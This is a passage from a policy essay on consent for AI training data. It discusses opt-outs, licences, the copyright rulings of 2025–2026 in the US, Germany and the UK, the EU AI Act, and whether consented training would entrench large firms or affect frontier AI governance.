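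Public benefit is a poor reason to use the work of people who have refused, because honouring opt-outs barely affected the performance of small models. The argument is much stronger for using the work of people who haven't answered, since requiring everyone to agree first would reduce performance more.

### What valid consent would require

In medical research and European data protection law, consent generally counts only if it is informed, specific and free, and if the person can withdraw it later. *FicSim* (2025) shows that a dataset can meet this standard. It is a collection of fan fiction for testing how well software judges how similar stories are. The site hosting the stories already permitted academic researchers to collect some data, but *FicSim*'s developers also wrote to each author, explained the project and its privacy guarantees, and asked for a signed consent form. Authors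 could ask questions or withdraw at any time.

A high opt-in rate may be weak evidence that people understood what they were agreeing to. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two experiments in which people played a game where they accepted or rejected offers of money. Some players could choose whether their decisions would train an AI. Most agreed, but most didn't read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved like players who knew nothing about AI training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A longer explanation didn't hold people's attention for longer.

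Specific consent would let people allow some uses of their data and refuse others. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), by researchers at Sony AI, argues for more than a single yes or no. A musician might, for instance, allow training for a tool that cleans up recordings but not for one that imitates her voice. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), a study of creative workers, raises the need for later withdrawal. Almost all the workers thought that AI couldn't yet replace them, but many worried that it would improve. If it does, a permission they gave earlier could harm them.

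A CC BY licence from 2010 meets some of these conditions. The biologist who chose it could read its terms, and she agreed to uses that nobody had thought of yet, much as a donor can give to a charity without saying how to spend the money. That real choice makes her article a much better candidate than a page scraped from a blog. But she may never have contemplated AI training, so the licence is weak evidence that she agreed to it, even though it is sound permission. The Unsplash photographers show that people can resent a use their licence allows. She also can't revoke the licence for copies already in circulation, and if her funder required open access, she wasn't entirely free to choose it. Some MIT Press authors believed that open access already permits training, while others replied that training breaks the bargain because authors get no credit.

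Accepting a platform's terms is a weaker form of consent. *A Shift In Artistic Practices through Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes it as implicit consent, because people must accept the terms to use the site. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) reports interviews with "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they could. Some knew that platforms were probably using their data but saw no way to refuse except by leaving. Another had felt informed when she agreed but later found that she couldn't always withdraw. Delegated consent, in which the platform sets the consent signal for its users, isn't the user's choice either.

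Jane Austen can't meet any of the conditions for consent. Whether that matters depends on why permission is owed. If it is owed to protect her livelihood, the duty ended when she died. If it is owed out of respect for her wishes, the duty may survive her death, as it does when people honour wills, but nobody knows what she would have wanted. An author who died in 1990 is a harder case. Her heirs may own the copyright and can sign a licence, but they would be deciding for someone who had never heard of a language model.

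### People whom no licence covers

Even if a developer obtained valid consent from every writer, artist and programmer in its corpus, the people who appear in their work would still have had no say. A newspaper can license a court report without asking the defendant, and a memoirist can license a chapter about her former husband without asking him. Longpre and colleagues note that models sometimes leak personal information from their training data, and the author's consent doesn't protect the people that information is about.

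A translator may lose work to a model trained entirely on licensed translations, and other translators' consent doesn't help her. Communities can also have a shared interest. *A Shift In Artistic Practices* likens scraping to the way colonial powers ignored cultural context and consent, but licences from individuals wouldn't fully answer that complaint. One speaker of a small language can license her recordings, but the resulting model will imitate the speech of everyone else who speaks that language. Longpre and colleagues add that a community may not want a system such as facial recognition to represent or "serve" it.

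People affected by a model's use can also have complaints that are unrelated to its training data. Suppose a benefits office rejects claims using a model trained only on public-domain government documents, gives no reasons and allows no appeal. The claimants have every right to complain, even though nobody could fault the training data. If a hospital used a model trained on scraped papers, but tested it carefully, published the results and let doctors overrule it, patients would have little to object to, though the researchers who wrote the papers might still object.

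It therefore helps to separate the legitimacy of a model's origin from the legitimacy of its use and control. The first depends on how the developer treated the people whose work went into the model, so creators' consent bears directly on it. The second depends on what people do with the model, who decides, and whether anyone can hold them to account. Getting consent from everyone the model affects would be impossible and sometimes wrong in principle, since nobody needs a rival's permission to open a bakery and a defendant shouldn't be able to veto a court report. People affected by a model need other protections, such as privacy law, a right of appeal and elected governments that can regulate the technology.

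The two kinds overlap when creators attach conditions to their consent. Some MIT Press authors thought it more appropriate to license their books to publicly controlled models that serve the public good, and a fifth of the artists would give their work for free if nobody profited from it. If enough creators held out for such terms, they could influence how companies use their models. A benefits claimant who has never published anything couldn't influence companies this way, because they have no work to license.

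## What courts and legislatures have done, and whether consented training would change the politics

Creators can hold out for better terms only if developers need their permission. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported in November that American courts had not settled whether developers need it. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, counted more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies by June, so courts have many chances to settle the question.

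The table lists the main rulings and rules, and what a developer gains under each by using data whose owners agreed.

| Ruling or rule | What it decided or requires | Benefit of consented data |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, US, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't | Little, since buying a copy was enough |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, US, June 2025 | Training was fair use because the authors had no evidence of harm to their market | Protection from authors with better evidence |
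| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, US, September 2026 | Copying a rival's summaries to train a competing search engine wasn't fair use | Protection, if the rival will sell a licence |
| Copyright Office report, US, May 2025 | Some training is fair use and some isn't (not binding) | A safe course where licences are available |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Germany, November 2025 | A model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them | A licence can cover memorised text |
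| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, UK, November 2025 | A model trained abroad wasn't itself an infringing copy | Little, if training takes place abroad |
| AI Act, EU | Developers must respect opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data | Easier paperwork, but no exemption |
| AB 412, California bill | Developers would have to list the registered works they used | An easier list to compile |

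### The American rulings

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup considered Anthropic's training separately from how it got the books. He found that training was fair use, and so was buying printed books, scanning them and throwing the paper away. He found that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not fair use. A developer could therefore comply with his ruling by buying one second-hand copy of each book without asking any author, and lawful purchase is a much weaker condition than consent.

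The pirated library led to the $1.5 billion settlement. According to Mills, the settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. It resolved past claims and gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Chhabria decided *Kadrey* for Meta. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found the use highly transformative, meaning its purpose was very different from that of the original books, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm. They had no evidence of such harm. Chhabria thought other authors might win by showing that machine-written books were flooding the market for theirs, a theory called market dilution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that both judges ruled only on the facts before them.

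The authors suing Meta, including Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, asked Chhabria in June 2026 to authorise an appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). They argued that judges had already answered the same new question differently, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

The first American appeals ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, in a dispute that began in 2020. Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a search engine for lawyers, hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its legal database, Westlaw. The "great" passage was usually the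 one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed with a trial judge that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that this wasn't fair use. Ross's product showed users only passages from court opinions, which have no copyright, and never the headnotes themselves. Judge Montgomery-Reeves still called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which one company copied another's work to compete with it. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her description of the use as "minimally transformative at best".

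In April 2026, the court found that a website was probably making fair use of building standards it had republished word for word, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler (2026). The site's purpose was to tell people what the law is, and the standards' owner hadn't proved that it lost sales. Ross, by contrast, advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system wasn't generative, and the decision binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Madigan (2026) states the rights holders' view in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the rule that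 copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

### Whether an unpaid licence fee counts as harm

The fourth fair use factor is the effect of the copying on the market for the work. When a developer trains on a novel without paying, treating the lost licence fee as market harm is circular, because the developer owed the novelist a fee only if the use wasn't fair, which is what the court is trying to decide. If judges always counted the lost fee, this factor would favour the copyright owner in every case.

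Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count the loss of licensing opportunities as harm for this reason. The Third Circuit did count it, finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing", in a passage that Mills quotes. Thomson Reuters had not sold such licences to others, but it was training its own AI products on the headnotes, and the court thought that was enough. The trial judge had already counted this loss as harm, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains.

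The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because American courts generally don't let owners claim lost licensing fees for transformative uses. The California judges thought training a language model was highly transformative, while the Third Circuit thought Ross's use was barely transformative. Mills goes too far in reading the Third Circuit's ruling as a general ban on unlicensed training wherever a licensing market exists, because Ross was also competing directly with the owner.

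The US Copyright Office concluded in a 2025 report that unlicensed training is harder to justify where licences are available or likely to be feasible. If some kind of work proves impossible to license, there is no licensing market to harm, and the market-harm factor in fair use may favour the developer. Every working licence scheme therefore strengthens the case against training without one. The Office advised the government not to intervene and to let the licensing market develop.

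Both sides are now arguing this point in New York, where a single judge, Sidney Stein, is hearing the lawsuits that *The New York Times*, authors and others brought against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, filed a brief there in October 2026. It cites deals by the *Times* with Amazon, by the publisher Axel Springer with OpenAI and by record companies with several AI firms as evidence that a market exists (Copyright Alliance, 2026).

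The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI on 1 September. It argued that the country has a strong interest in a competitive AI industry, partly for national security. It also called market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory because it blames developers for works that don't infringe (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). The department added that requiring "paid licensing" would disadvantage American companies (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). Its position is much friendlier to developers than the Copyright Office's. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, mostly agrees with the department, which treats training as a separate question from whether a model's output infringes.

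The national security argument doesn't always work. Ross lost even though it had told the Third Circuit in March that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security because the government relies on AI models, an argument reported in Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

### How evidence about open-data models enters the cases

A defendant claiming fair use doesn't have to prove that it had no alternative, but doing so can help. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court let a game maker copy Sega's code because that was the only way to learn how to make games that ran on Sega's console. An AI developer could similarly argue that it has to copy books to learn the unprotected facts and patterns in them.

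Comma weakens OpenAI's argument because it roughly matched early Llama models without unlicensed books. It doesn't refute the argument, which was about leading models, and a developer could cite Comma to show what giving up unlicensed text would sacrifice. The controlled experiments are better evidence for either side, though only for small models.

Thomson Reuters made the closest thing to an open-data argument in a decided case. It claimed that Ross could have built its product from the court opinions it already had, as Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026) describes. Ross had about ten million opinions, but these supplied only the answers. It also needed thousands of questions. Copying saved it money and effort, but it could have paid lawyers to write the questions without looking at Westlaw.

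So far, the main American rulings have depended on the purpose of the copying, competition with the copyright owner and where the copies came from. None relies on an experiment comparing open with unlicensed data. Judge Chhabria treated necessity as a reason to pay. If copyrighted works are as necessary as the companies say, he wrote, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders for it".

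Rights holders say that developers can manage without unlicensed work, and also that this work is so valuable that developers should pay a lot for it. The two claims can be hard to reconcile, and a rights holder who cites Comma to support the first risks weakening the second. Nobody paid for the text in the Common Pile, so the model is evidence that free alternatives exist, not that people will buy licences. Good free alternatives would lower the price of a licence. The deals behind Suno v6 are much better evidence of a licensing market.

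### Europe and the United Kingdom

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT would reproduce much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in reply to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA in November 2025, though the judgment was open to appeal. It held that the model contained copies of the lyrics. It also held that the text and data mining exception didn't cover those copies, because the exception allows copying for analysis and storing whole lyrics in a model goes beyond that. A developer that obeys every opt-out could therefore still infringe if its model memorises songs.

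A week earlier, the High Court in London reached a nearly opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images dropped its main claim during the trial because it couldn't show that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK. It argued instead that the model itself was an illegal copy brought into the country. The judge disagreed because the weights don't store Getty's photographs. She did find some trademark infringement in pictures that carried Getty's watermark, and she later allowed Getty to appeal. The two rulings differ partly because OpenAI's model could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word.

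The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect opt-outs, as *Who sets the consent signal?* explains, and to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers name the large public datasets they used and the domains from which they scraped the most text. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. The copyright duties also apply to free and open-source models. A developer that uses only openly licensed text can fill in the template more easily but gets no other benefit. The summary covers paid licences only in general terms, so the public learns less about a licensed archive than about a scraped website.

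The UK's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in the country generally needs permission. The government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out in December 2024, and creators objected strongly. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option, which left the existing law in place. The Getty case shows that this law achieves little if a developer can train elsewhere and then sell its model to British customers.

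### Whether it would make peace with creators

Consented training would remove the main legal ground for most of the lawsuits, because an owner who has licensed a work can't complain that the developer copied it. But a developer that reaches agreement with some owners can still be in dispute with others, as Suno is with Universal and Sony.

Licensed models can also infringe. The photographers' licences would be no defence if Disney objected to CommonCanvas's pictures of Elsa.

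Disputes between creators and the companies that hold their rights would probably grow, because those companies have often signed deals without asking the creators. Illustrators who now blame OpenAI or Midjourney might blame their agencies instead.

Consent also does little about competition from AI. A novelist who refused to license her books could still lose readers to a model trained on other people's books. Her legal position would be worse than it is today, because a copyright claim requires copying. Nobody would have copied her work, so Chhabria's dilution theory couldn't help her. Consented training would resolve much of the complaint that AI developers take people's work, but people could still object that AI replaces workers.

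### Whether it would entrench the largest companies

California's AB 412, which the state Senate was considering in June 2026, would require developers to keep a list of every registered copyrighted work they used, but not to get consent. In an Electronic Frontier Foundation article on Techdirt, Joe Mullin calls keeping such a list practically impossible. For instance, software companies can register code without making it public, so developers have nothing to compare their data with.

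The bill exempts universities and government bodies but covers anyone else who offers a generative model to Californians, including a hobbyist who modifies an existing one. Mullin expects large companies to hire compliance teams and small ones to give up. A rule requiring permission for each work would presumably be even harder to follow, because the developer would have to find every owner and also get an answer.

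Rights holders reply that licensing supports innovation, the argument in Kupferschmid's title. Some evidence supports them. Bria and Moonvalley were start-ups when they licensed their data, and nearly all the companies on Fairly Trained's list make music or voice models, not large general-purpose ones. Small companies can afford licences if they need only a few catalogues. But a general-purpose language model needs far more, and three-year licences for the titles in Books3 alone would cost nearly a billion dollars at HarperCollins's price.

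The current legal uncertainty also favours rich companies. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and stay in business. Ross shut down in 2021, five years before the appeals court ruled, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). A small developer that relies on fair use may be ruined by legal costs even if it would eventually have won.

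Ross is also the clearest example of what the EFF fears. Stevens & Lee report that, according to Thomson Reuters, Ross turned to the contractor only after Thomson Reuters had refused to license its content. Thomson Reuters then used the same headnotes to train its own AI search tool. Ross couldn't buy a license at any price, and the right to refuse one helped Thomson Reuters keep a cheaper competitor out of the market. Thomson Reuters had good reason to refuse a rival, but many other owners of large archives now build AI products too and will often be in the same position. Google and Meta would also benefit if accepting a platform's terms counted as consent, because they hold enormous amounts of their users' text, pictures and video.

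Sellers can become entrenched in the same way as buyers. The Justice Department warned that a ruling against OpenAI could disadvantage smaller publishers (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times*). This is plausible if AI companies sign deals only with the best-known newspapers. Collective licences are meant to prevent this, but the British scheme is only just starting.

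The objection is therefore strong against requiring an individually negotiated licence for every work, especially if owners can grant exclusive licences. It is much weaker against collective licences with standard prices, and it hardly applies to openly licensed data, which a student can download on the same terms as Google. Public spending on open corpora would probably help small developers more than a licensing requirement or a few more years of litigation.

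### Whether it would help audits and public models

Researchers can check claims about a model more easily when its training data is public. Fan and colleagues could measure the effect of opt-outs because FineWeb-Edu is public, and the MixtureVitae team could search its corpus for leaked test questions. The Norwegian researchers couldn't check what Mistral 7B was trained on. Outsiders with access to training data can also look for personal information and see which groups or subjects are missing.

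However, rights holders who consent to training don't necessarily consent to publication. HarperCollins's deal forbids users to retrieve more than 200 consecutive words, so the buyer could hardly post the books online for auditors. Warner's recordings presumably couldn't be posted either. In Norway, rights holders agreed to an experiment and then objected to the release of some of the models. The paid licences that give owners the most control usually allow the least public inspection.

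FineWeb is public, but the owners of its pages never agreed to their inclusion, so it faces legal risk. Books3 was also public until a Danish anti-piracy group had it taken offline in 2023, which made experiments that used it hard to repeat. Only open licences and the public domain give both a right to train and a secure right to share the corpus. They are particularly suitable for universities and governments, which usually can't accept much legal risk and want others to be able to reuse their work.

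Apertus shows that a public project doesn't need permission from everyone whose pages it uses, but it then faces some legal and political uncertainty. A public model trained only on open text would face less uncertainty but perform worse. A regulator could inspect private archives in confidence, which would help catch a developer that lied about its licences. Fairly Trained doesn't currently carry out such inspections.

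An audit of the training data reveals only part of what people want to know about a model. Someone could read every document in the Common Pile and still be unable to predict whether a model trained on it will mislead its users. Post-training changes behaviour a great deal, and testing the finished model is a more direct way to find dangerous abilities.

### What it would mean for the most powerful systems

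Most arguments in 2026 about governing frontier AI have little to do with copyright. Governments and companies have argued about who should test models before release, what to do when AI agents break into computer systems, and who should control the strongest models. These arguments depend on what a system can do. An agent that can find and exploit a flaw in a hospital's software is just as dangerous to the hospital if every programmer whose code it was trained on consented.

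Some of the abilities that worry security experts are the ones a consent rule would restrict least. Open corpora have plenty of code and science but little modern fiction or everyday conversation. Training only on them would probably weaken a model's fiction writing much more than its ability to read source code. A better way to make AI safer by restricting data would be to restrict dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, whatever its licence.

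Could a consent rule at least slow everything down? That depends on how strict it is:

- An opt-out rule would barely slow development, judging by the removal experiments with small models.
- A rule that allowed paid licences would cost money and months of negotiation, which the richest companies could probably manage.
- A rule that allowed only open text might set a developer back by years, though nobody has measured the loss in a large model.

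A setback of this kind might happen only once. A company that lost two years of progress and then improved as quickly as before would reach every later level of capability two years late. A shortage of text could also slow improvement, since data becomes less useful when repeated, but developers would look for ways around the shortage. They could put more effort into maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and less into general knowledge. They could also collect more data from their users, or use synthetic text from models trained on unlicensed work. A rule that did not cover such synthetic text would therefore be easy to evade, and would favour companies that had trained a strong model before it took effect.

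People who want AI development to slow down might support a consent rule as the restriction most likely to win votes from people who don't worry about catastrophic risks. But the rule would not reliably slow development. It would apply the same terms to a small poetry model and a powerful hacking agent, and developers could satisfy it by paying for licenses.

### Training in another country

Copyright law applies country by country, so a strict rule in one place gives developers a reason to train in another. Singapore allows copying for computational analysis, including commercial work, and doesn't let copyright owners remove this right by contract. Japan's exception is also broad, though it doesn't apply when the use would unreasonably harm the owner. The Getty case suggests that developers can avoid a strict rule by training elsewhere, at least if the English courts continue to hold that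 a model isn't an infringing copy.

The AI Act is meant to prevent this by regulating sales. Its Recital 106 states that anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU should respect opt-outs, even if the model was trained elsewhere, so that nobody gains an advantage from weaker rules abroad. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts this with the American brief, which describes not having to pay for licenses as a national advantage. A recital explains a law and isn't binding by itself, and it is unclear how far courts will apply European opt-outs to copies made outside the EU.

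The German approach could matter more. If a model contains copies of the songs it has memorised, making those copies available in Germany may infringe German copyright even if the training was lawful elsewhere. That approach would protect only text that a model can reproduce, so a novelist whose book shaped the model slightly, without leaving a recognisable passage in it, would not be protected.

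Rules on selling AI models work best in a market too valuable for companies to leave. The EU is probably large enough to make developers keep records and obey opt-outs, since doing so costs little. If it instead required permission for every work, some developers might withhold their best models from Europe, and Europeans could still download open-weight models from abroad. The United States has more influence because most of the leading developers work there. Its government has told a court that it doesn't want developers to have to pay for training data.
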